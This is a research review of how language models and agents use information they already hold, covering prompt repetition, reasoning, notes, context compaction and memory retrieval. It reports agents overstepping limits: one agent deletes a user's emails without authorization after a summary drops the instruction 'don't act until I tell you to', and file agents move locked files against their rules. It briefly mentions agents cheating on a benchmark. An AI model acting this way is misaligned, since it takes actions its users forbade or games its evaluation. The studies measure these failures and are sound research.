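Outside an experiment, the correct pair must be found before it can be inserted. The simplest alternative is to repeat the whole prompt. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help. The largest gains came on tasks built to show the effect, such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

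Leviathan and colleagues attribute the gain to the order in which models process text. A token's hidden state can depend only on earlier tokens, so when a question follows a list, the list's hidden states can't depend on the question. In the second copy of the list, they can. If this is right, repetition lets the model encode information that it could not have encoded the first time. This explanation can't account for Karim and colleagues' results, however, because all their copies came before the question.

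With step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. The researchers expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt. The benefit also varies between models. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, found that repeating the prompt helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku.

Repeating a very long prompt takes a lot of compute, so a program may instead repeat only the relevant parts. *ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) selects these parts using the model's own attention. It measures how strongly the last eight tokens of the prompt attend to each earlier token, then copies the highest-scoring sentences to just before the question. It then selects more sentences with those copies in place, keeping the full text throughout. Across eight datasets with prompts of 128,000 tokens and three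 models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 24% to 30%.

Results varied widely around that average. Qwen3-4B went from 4% to 30% on one set of trivia questions, while Qwen3-8B lost a point on a multiple-choice test. The gains suggest that a model's attention can be used to find useful sentences even when its answer is wrong, much as probes could locate a key-value pair that the model failed to report. But a six-point gain is much smaller than the near-complete recovery in the oracle condition. Imperfect selection may not be the only reason, since the tasks are harder and the prompts much longer.

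Du and colleagues tried a method that addresses distance and length together. The model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 36% to 67%. Without any filler, accuracy rose from 71% to 76%, so copying helped somewhat even when there was nothing to remove. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions about long collections of documents.

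The method depends on accurate copying, because the second prompt no longer contains the original text. Du and colleagues did not report results for open models on the document questions, because failed recitations made the models' answers worse.

Copying within a single long response may not have the same benefit. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that models solving mathematics problems in 64,000-token prompts were less accurate when their reasoning repeated more of the prompt. The accuracy of two Qwen3.5 models fell to 0% at the highest levels of copying, mostly because they ran out of room to finish. Accuracy also fell for Claude Opus 4.5, although its reasoning did not get longer. These are correlations, and hard problems might cause both the copying and the errors. Unlike Du and colleagues' method, this kind of copying also leaves the long prompt in place.

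### Models released in 2026

Zhang and colleagues' tests included four newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. At 64K with worked solutions as filler, three did about as well with the problem in the middle as at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. With unanswered problems as filler, all four lost 18 to 54 points. At 8K, adding a copy of the problem at the end brought them close to their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. The researchers did not test this at 64K.

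The strongest closed models have quickly improved at finding items in long prompts. OpenAI's eight-needle test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks the model for a particular one. As text length grew from under 8,000 tokens to between 512,000 and a million, GPT-5.4's score fell from 97.3% to 36.6% and GPT-5.5's from 98.1% to 74.0%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by CodingFleet. Software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at the longest lengths.

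Length still affects tasks that require more than finding an item. In GraphWalks, the model must trace paths through a network whose links fill the prompt. On one version of this test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, according to Agentpedia's summary of the model's system card. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests reasoning over long medical records, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of 43.9%. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the difficulty comes from length, because the records are also fragmented and the reasoning is hard. These scores measure only the models' outputs, so they don't show whether the right answer was decodable when a model failed, or whether restating the evidence would have helped.

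## Do written reasoning and notes make hidden information usable?

When a model answers better after reasoning step by step (chain of thought) or keeping notes, it may have written out information that its hidden states already contained, which would close an encoding-output gap. It may instead have worked out new information, in which case there was no gap to close.

### Copying hidden states out of failed reasoning

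Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for right answers in the hidden states of reasoning that had gone wrong. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set when told to reason step by step, but only 8.7% when told to give just the final number. The researchers saved the hidden states of every token in the written reasoning, then patched them, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt for the same problem.

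At least one patch led LLaMA to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the 211 on which the reasoning itself had failed. This is a generous standard, because each problem got roughly 2,700 attempts, one for each of about 170 reasoning tokens at each of 16 of the model's 32 layers. When the reasoning had failed, a median of 8% of patches worked.

As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time, so most individual successes depended on what the copied state contained. The 99.5% is still hard to interpret, because if a random vector succeeds this often, thousands of them per problem might also solve most problems at least once. The researchers did not report what share of problems random vectors would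 solve that way.

After a patch, LLaMA often wrote out steps, although the prompt forbade it. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but only 10.8% when it gave just a number, hardly more than without patching. States copied from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often (33.6%) than states from the last quarter (22.0%), the reverse of what one would expect if they carried the finished answer.

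In one problem, a plane covers 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the model must find how many more hours the plane needs to fly another 2,000 miles. LLaMA reached the right answer, 5, in its reasoning but then wrongly subtracted the first 3 hours. When the researchers patched in a state from the word "Rate", the model wrote a new calculation and stopped at 5. The copied state may have carried a useful start on the problem, or it may only have switched the model from answering to calculating.

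### Directions built from known answers

In their follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the successful patches into steering vectors. For each question, they averaged the states that had produced the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Full reasoning reached 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens.

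This is an oracle condition, because sorting the states requires knowing the right answer. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses between two answers or among listed options. If the right answer is "yes", the successful states are those that made the model answer "yes", and their average may well produce "yes" whether or not the model had solved the question. The three tasks with numerical answers are harder to explain this way. On those tasks, the model still wrote out short calculations, using 39 tokens on GSM8K instead of 179.

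The method didn't work without the known answers. Using a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% for LLaMA and 50% for Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone, but this didn't improve accuracy. As with Nadaf's steering vectors, a right answer produced by the method doesn't show that the model had it beforehand.

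### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, argue that reasoning models have an answer long before they can output it. On 500 mathematics problems, they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after the first tenth. From that point, they forced an immediate answer by appending words that announce the final answer, and separately let the model continue freely eight times per problem. At least six of the eight continuations were right on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, while the forced answer was 50.

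The free continuations were about as long as the reasoning they replaced, so the model had room to calculate the answer after the cut. Wang and Zhu did not examine hidden states, and one of their baselines suggests that later calculation explains much of the result. When the model solved each problem eight times from scratch and they took the most common answer, accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower. By this standard, most answers were "recoverable" before the model had written anything. On harder science questions, starting from scratch lowered accuracy by 14 to 20 points, so the early reasoning helped there, though it may have supplied a partial result rather than the answer.

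Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. On 29 problems, Qwen3-8B answered wrongly after its full reasoning but correctly when the reasoning was stopped early. In the full reasoning, it had reached the right answer and then replaced it.

### Keeping track of locked files

The studies above all used questions that stay the same while the model works. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gave agents a task in which the relevant facts change. An agent manages three log files and a report. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a message reports that a background job has toggled the lock on a named file, but not whether the file is now locked. If beta.log began unlocked and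 the job has toggled its lock once, it is now locked.

The whole history of messages and commands stays in the prompt, and a simple program that replays the events gets every lock right. The information is therefore always present, but the agent has to combine several messages to use it.

Reasoning could help the agent work out which files are locked just before it acts, or give it a written record to look up later. The chat format of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, removes earlier reasoning from the prompt but keeps the agent's replies, which often contain short notes. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned and what earlier text it kept. The table shows how often the agent's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

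| Reasons before each command | Keeps from earlier turns, besides commands | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Nothing | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Notes and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each command lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the agent could no longer see that reasoning at the next turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B also completed the task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning, compared with 44% without, so it did not avoid violations by doing less.

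Keeping the reasoning mattered more in longer episodes. It lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7% in episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles. In the shorter episodes, it also raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 12.7 points, and that agent finished with the report locked more often.

Notes also helped an agent that did not reason. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from episodes in which the agent had reasoned, then had the model choose the next command without reasoning. When they kept the earlier notes in the prompt, violations fell from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding the full earlier reasoning brought no further improvement. The notes came from an agent that had reasoned, so the model could reuse its earlier conclusions.

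Part of this improvement came from the model acting less. Qwen3.5-9B made 27 safe moves of log files with notes but no reasoning, compared with 67 with reasoning but no notes. The content of the notes also mattered. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 violations when the researchers kept only sentences about which files were locked, but 8 when they kept only sentences that combined a file's lock with an action, such as moving or checking the file. Qwen3-8B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

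### Notes that go out of date

A note can be correct when the agent writes it and wrong two turns later. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points per model where an earlier note correctly recorded a log file as unlocked. They then compared the agent's next command with and without a message that the background job had just toggled that file's lock. Moving the file is correct unless the toggle has locked it, in which case moving it breaks the rule.

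| Agent | Qwen3-8B moves the file: no toggle | Qwen3-8B: after toggle | Qwen3.5-9B: no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B: after toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times out of 75 when it had the outdated note and 10 times when it did not. The note made the agent much more likely to move the file, which was useful until the file was locked, but the agent hardly changed its behavior afterward. The agent without notes was no better at tracking the change, since it moved the file 10 times whether or not it was locked. For Qwen3.5-9B, the notes did not increase unsafe moves.

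Reasoning made both agents respond to the new event, whether or not they had notes. With both reasoning and notes, Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file 21 times. In all 21 cases, the background job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked, even though it sometimes described the file as toggled "again".

The researchers then labeled each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4", and explained in the prompt that different lines were different events. In a rerun of the experiment, this cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels did not reveal whether any file was locked, so the model still had to work that out. They had no clear benefit when the model did not reason.

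### An accurate table in place of reasoning

If reasoning helps only by establishing which files are locked, a correct list of the locks should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved prompts per model, changing only the text that came just before the agent's command. They tried the model's own reasoning, dots filling the same number of tokens, reasoning from a different episode, and an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The table below gives the number of violations out of all attempts to move or delete a file.

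| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of the files | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots made no clear difference, although repeating "Let me think." had helped Gemini recall facts. The accurate table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but much less than the model's own reasoning did. The table also made Qwen3-8B act more and check a file's lock only 18 times instead of 155, so total violations did not fall.

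The models moved files that the table listed as locked, even though they could read the table. When asked whether a file was locked, they gave scores that separated locked from unlocked files almost perfectly.

Most of Qwen3-8B's violations in the original episodes also did not depend on keeping track of toggles. Without reasoning, it made 112 violations involving log files, and in 106 of them the last value it had seen for the file was "locked", with no toggle since. When asked on similar prompts whether such a file was locked, the same model answered almost perfectly. It could report the fact but often did not act on it, which is the clearest encoding-output gap in the study. Reasoning nearly eliminated this kind of error.

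### Swapping the reasoning

To test whether the agent acts on its reasoning or on the history, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file began locked or unlocked. They let the model reason about each version and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way. The correct information in the history still affected the probability of the command, so the model was using it in that sense. But the effect was seldom large enough to change the choice, and the model acted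 on the false reasoning.

The result also held for Qwen3-8B when the background job had toggled the file once, so the model had to update the original value. Without reasoning, the model tended to follow the outdated value, moving the locked file in 17 of 122 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Swapping changed little for Qwen3.5-9B after a toggle, because that model rarely moved the file after reasoning in either version.

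When the researchers changed "locked" to "unlocked", or the reverse, wherever the model's own reasoning explicitly gave the file's status, and left the rest alone, whether the agent moved the file changed in just one pair. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion that only the report was unlocked, and the agent acted on that conclusion. This may explain why the accurate table, which supplied the facts but not the step from those facts to a permitted command, was not enough.

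### What the model could report without reasoning

The remaining question is whether the hidden state already contained the file's current lock status before the model reasoned. Mouseli and Moayedi compared the logits for "locked" and "unlocked" when they asked the model directly about a file. For Qwen3-8B, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.99 when the last value in the prompt was still current. When an odd number of toggles had made that value outdated, the AUROC fell to 0.28, well below chance, because the model tended to give the old value. The AUROC rose to 0.77 after the model reasoned.

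Linear probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states showed a similar decline. Their AUROC averaged about 0.9 for current values and 0.54 to 0.61 for outdated ones, depending on the layer. Overall, they were about as accurate as a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt. The probes used only the last prompt token, so the updated value may have been encoded at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. But these results give little reason to think the model had the updated value but failed to state it.

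Qwen3.5-9B fits this account less well. Its AUROC on outdated values was 0.56 both before and after reasoning, even though reasoning greatly reduced its violations. Its reasoning must have helped in some way that answers about the lock do not reflect.

In activation patching, copying states from the question's token positions had a large effect on the answer about a lock, while the command to move a file depended more on states from the earlier history. The directions that carried the answer had almost no effect on the command.

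Both explanations of reasoning apply to this task, but to different errors. After a toggle, reasoning mostly worked out a value that the model did not otherwise have in a readable form. When the lock had not changed, the model already had the value, and reasoning led the model to use it when choosing a command. The models were small, came from one developer, and always had the full history. Notes may matter more when an agent has lost part of its history to compaction.

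### A secret that is nowhere in the transcript

In the file task, an agent that discards its reasoning can work out the locks again from the messages. It couldn't do this with information that was never in the shared conversation. In hangman, for example, the host chooses a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter occurs. A reasoning model can choose the word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning before the next turn. The model then computes its hidden states from the remaining text, which doesn't contain the word.

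Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that this is a limit of the interface and not only of current models. Suppose the transcript shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "lane", and the player guesses K. The host must fill in the third letter if the secret is "cake" and reject the guess if it is "lane". An agent that sees only the transcript sees the same text in both cases, so it gives each possible reply the same probability either way and can't be guaranteed to reply correctly in both.

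The proof holds only if the agent could choose different secret words in the same situation, because it then has to store its choice somewhere to stay consistent. An agent that always chose "cake", or derived its word from the opening message by a fixed rule, could stay consistent without any memory.

To test consistency, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed word or another that fit the transcript. The agent passed if it confirmed only the revealed word and had not already given it away. A second task applied the same test to an agent playing a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the range of pass rates across four models, four retrieval systems and three ways of editing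 the private notes, with 50 games for each combination.

| What the agent can read | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The transcript and retrieved memories | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the agent chooses | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Private notes, updated by a fixed procedure | 30–100% | 16–96% |

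The four retrieval systems did poorly because they only store and retrieve information from the conversation, and the secret was not there. Private notes generally worked much better, especially when a program required the model to update them every turn instead of letting it decide. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of all the earlier reasoning. The secret never changes, so these notes couldn't go out of date as the notes about locks did.

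Memory did not solve every problem in the second task. Qwen3-32B passed at most 20% of the time with any method tested, and it often revealed the illness during the conversation.

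## Does external memory deliver the right information, and do agents apply it?

In most long tasks, the information an agent needs appeared earlier in the conversation, unlike the secret word in hangman, and the memory system has to bring it back when it becomes relevant. Suppose a user mentions a pollen allergy while asking for help with an email, and a month later asks the same agent to plan a spring picnic. If the agent suggests a flowering meadow, memory may have failed at any of four stages.

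| Stage | What went wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Not kept | The agent's summary or notes left out the allergy | Search the summary or store for it |
| Not retrieved | The store contains the allergy, but a search about picnics doesn't return it | Put the stored passage into the prompt |
| Not understood | The prompt contains the old email about sneezing, but the model doesn't infer an allergy | State the allergy outright in the prompt |
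| Not applied | The prompt states the allergy, and the model suggests the meadow anyway | Count the failures that remain |

In the first two cases, the allergy isn't in the prompt, so the model can't use it. Only the last case resembles an encoding-output gap, and the resemblance is loose because nearly all studies of agent memory measure only behavior.

### Does an agent still depend on its old plan?

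One study of context management does look at hidden states. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, ran Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Before the agent's second action, they asked it for a step-by-step plan. They then used a method they call replay pairing, which gives the model the same actions and observations twice, once with the exchange about the plan and once without it. Just before each later action, they compared the two hidden states at the last prompt token:

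contrast = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

The contrast is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers, the contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

The contrast can't show that the model soon stops relying on its plan. At the first action, the exchange has just taken place in one history and is missing from the other, so the states would probably differ a lot whatever the plan said. By the second action, both histories end with the same action and observation. Both also contain the thoughts the agent wrote while it could see the plan, and these may repeat parts of it. The histories also differ in length and token positions. In the version without the exchange, the model never saw the plan, whereas an agent whose old messages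 are gone has already acted on its plan. Mehta and Datta acknowledge these confounds. In an exploratory run on 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the contrast grew to about 0.13 instead of falling.

In a separate test, they deleted old messages for real. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 tasks five times under each of four policies.

| What the agent could still read | Runs that succeeded |
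|---|---|
| Full history | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| System prompt and last four messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus reminders triggered by a probe | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Keeping the plan recovered none of the 35 points lost. The deletion also removed earlier actions and observations, such as where the agent had already looked, and the agent may have needed these more than the plan. The comparison is rough, because the policies left the agent with different amounts of text, and Mehta and Datta had no task-level results to compute error bars from. But in another of their experiments, on 30 other tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the prompt also made little difference, changing the number of tasks solved by at most one.

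### What has to survive

If the plan isn't enough, one would like to know what is. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define a minimum. Two histories are equivalent if they call for the same responses to everything that may come later. If the possible histories fall into N such groups, the agent has to retain at least

log₂ N bits

In one example, an agent has been investigating a bug in how a program handles dates. It now only has to name the file to edit and choose between two date formats. Six different investigations lead to only four answers, so the agent needs to remember only two bits. Calculating this requires knowing what later steps might need, which a model writing a summary mid-task seldom knows.

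They also tested whether missing information causes errors or whether tasks that demand more memory are just harder. Four models had to store values and recall them later, while a program showed them only the four most recent of eight results they might need. When the value they had to recall was missing, the models were right 11.3% of the time. Restoring the value raised this to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered it to 0%. The models could clearly do the task, which after the restoration only required repeating a value shown to them.

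A program can discard information it needs even when its memory store has room for it. In a task that required adding up earlier results, the store had room for all 16 results that could matter. Accuracy was 93% when the program kept exactly those 16, but 41% when it discarded the least recently used results. Restoring the discarded results brought accuracy back to 93%.

Real agents usually rely on summaries, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much summarizing hurts an agent's performance. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. Averaged across twelve recent summarizer models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did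 best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, finishing 68.5%.

The summaries may not account for all of that loss. The agent was allowed only as many further actions as the successful run had taken, so one extra lookup could make it fail, and three successes on a task don't guarantee a fourth. The differences between kinds of task are more informative. When the interruption came three quarters of the way through instead of a quarter, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% on web searches but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% on coding tasks. Changes to code stay in the files, while the evidence from a search exists only in the history. In a separate coding test, agents that received only the partly edited files, with no summary, still finished 58% to 72% of the tasks.

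When a summary left something out, agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, and agents given those were more likely to stop too early. Checking only whether a summary mentions the finding would miss this error.

Compaction may hardly affect an agent's score when progress is saved in files and time is plentiful. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents work for hours on tasks such as reproducing research papers. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive, scoring 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. Saving the full history to a file before each summary,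 so that the agent could look things up, did not improve on ordinary summaries.

### Rules are easier to lose than goals

An agent can lose its instructions without its score changing. In one of that study's benchmarks, agents must rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet, or building their version around the original. These three rules appear only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Since each summary builds on the last, a lost rule cannot be recovered. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules did not start it.

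They also examined 269 constraints users gave in real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but those files contain no trace of an instruction not to touch something.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such instructions side constraints and shows what can happen when they are lost. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it. The user then prompted the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30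 of them.

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the constraint. Most of the violations therefore look like failures to keep the instruction. But when the user restated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. These are failures to apply the instruction, since it was in the latest message, and perhaps happened because some summaries had redescribed the task as deleting emails.

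In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods they tried kept 17% of these constraints on average. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in bug reports. Retention was much higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it also helped, but not enough to make retention reliable.

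Extracting the constraints separately worked better than relying on the summarizer to keep them. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint into a list, which a program appended to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. Another model then had to choose between two responses, one of which respected the constraint. Its accuracy rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

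### Facts that the search doesn't find

A system that stores everything still has to find the right piece. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them. The search methods were keyword search, which looks for shared words; embedding search, which compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text; and a combined method, which pools the results of both and has a language model rank them. The test used LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations, with 1,540 questions about what the speakers had said. For each question, GPT-5-mini received the five stored items that the search ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

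| What the system stores | Keyword search | Embedding search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Summaries of sessions | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |

Average accuracy varied by 20 points across search methods, from 57.1% to 77.2%. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of storage at 3 to 8 points, but in their results the best and worst storage methods differ by about 8 points with two of the search methods and by 13 with keyword search. They conclude that retrieval matters most, but this depends heavily on how badly keyword search did. Switching from embedding search to the combined method added only 4 points on average, less than could be gained by storing the raw conversation instead of summaries.

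They also had a language model classify the errors. The system answered between 11% and 46% of all questions incorrectly because the retrieved items were insufficient, and only 4% to 8% incorrectly even though the prompt contained at least one relevant item. The larger category covers failures at both of the first two stages, since it includes facts that the system never stored in enough detail. As search improves, a larger share of the errors occurs despite a relevant item in the prompt. That share was an eighth with raw conversation and keyword search, and a third with the combined method.

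In a more direct test, *MEMTIER* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model answered 35% of questions about earlier sessions correctly with its usual retrieval, and 55% when the researchers supplied the sessions that contained the answer. The paper calls retrieval the dominant bottleneck, but the model still got 45% of the questions wrong with perfect retrieval, more than twice the share that perfect retrieval corrected. Reading the right text is evidently also a problem for a small model. How the agent searches also matters. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) found that searching an organized memory in several steps recovered answers that a single search had missed.

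All these questions mention what the search needs to find. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the request doesn't. For example, a user who once mentioned having a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but the request doesn't mention pets and the earlier message doesn't mention flowers. The search has to select the earlier message as relevant before the language model, which has information about lilies and cats, can process it together with the request.

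Each of their 125 tasks places such a fact in a long chat history, followed by 38 more sessions. They asked about the fact directly, then made a request that it should affect, and checked whether the fact had reached the prompt.

| Condition | Answers a direct question | Fact reaches the prompt on the indirect request | Applies the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six memory systems | 76–100% | 1–12% | 3–14% |
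| Simple embedding search, best version | 98% | 6% | 16% |
| Profile always in the prompt | 98% | – | 69% |
| Only the fact and the request | – | 100% | 84% |

A few answers were right without the fact, presumably because a cautious reply about lilies may mention cats anyway. Allowing more searches did not help much, as an agent that could search up to fifteen times applied the fact in at most 7% of cases. To find the fact, an agent would have to recall, unprompted, that lilies are dangerous to cats and then search for whether the user has a cat.

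The profile was a text file of up to 200 lines, which a model rewrote after every session. The model answered almost every direct question correctly from the profile, so the facts were nearly always in it, yet it failed to apply them in 31% of the tasks. When the model was given only the relevant fact with the request, it failed in 16%. The 15-point difference may be due to placing the fact among many others.

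The tasks don't show how often this problem arises in ordinary use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because the fact resembled the request, which selected for poor retrieval. The scoring also doesn't penalize needless warnings, so an agent that mentioned every allergy in every reply could score well.

### Facts that agents recall but don't use

The picnic example comes from Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, who tested recall and use of the same information. Their Know test asks a direct question, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. Their Act test makes a request that the fact should influence, such as planning the picnic, without mentioning it. They measured

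utilization rate = (facts recalled and applied) / (facts recalled)

across 1,000 user preferences, a term that here includes allergies and other health conditions. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, applied about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini applied 16.3% when it had the whole history, about 30,000 tokens on average. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, the same model applied 54.6%. These rates cover different preferences, because each system recalled a different set, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that a short, plain statement is easier to act on than a long transcript. Health conditions had the lowest utilization rate of any kind of preference.

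To locate the failures, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test, and repeated the Act test under two oracle conditions. In one, the prompt included the original conversation snippet. In the other, it included a sentence stating the preference, such as that the user has a pollen allergy. They attributed a failure to retrieval if the snippet was enough to correct the answer, to comprehension if only the plain statement corrected it, and to application if neither did.

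| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied it | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

When users stated a preference directly, the main failure was that a request about something else did not retrieve it, as in the lilies example. When they only hinted at a preference, the model more often had the right snippet but did not use it.

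Comprehension failures are hard to separate from application failures, though. In the directly stated cases, the snippet contained something like a complaint about hay fever every spring, which is easy to understand. Yet in 34.8% of those cases, the model failed with the snippet and succeeded with the plain statement. It may have understood the snippet but not treated it as relevant to a picnic until a separate sentence drew attention to it. So the share of failures in which the model had the information in front of it and didn't use it is between 16%, counting only application failures, and 69%, counting comprehension failures as well. A probe for the allergy on the snippet prompts could narrow that range, but GPT-4o-mini is a closed model.

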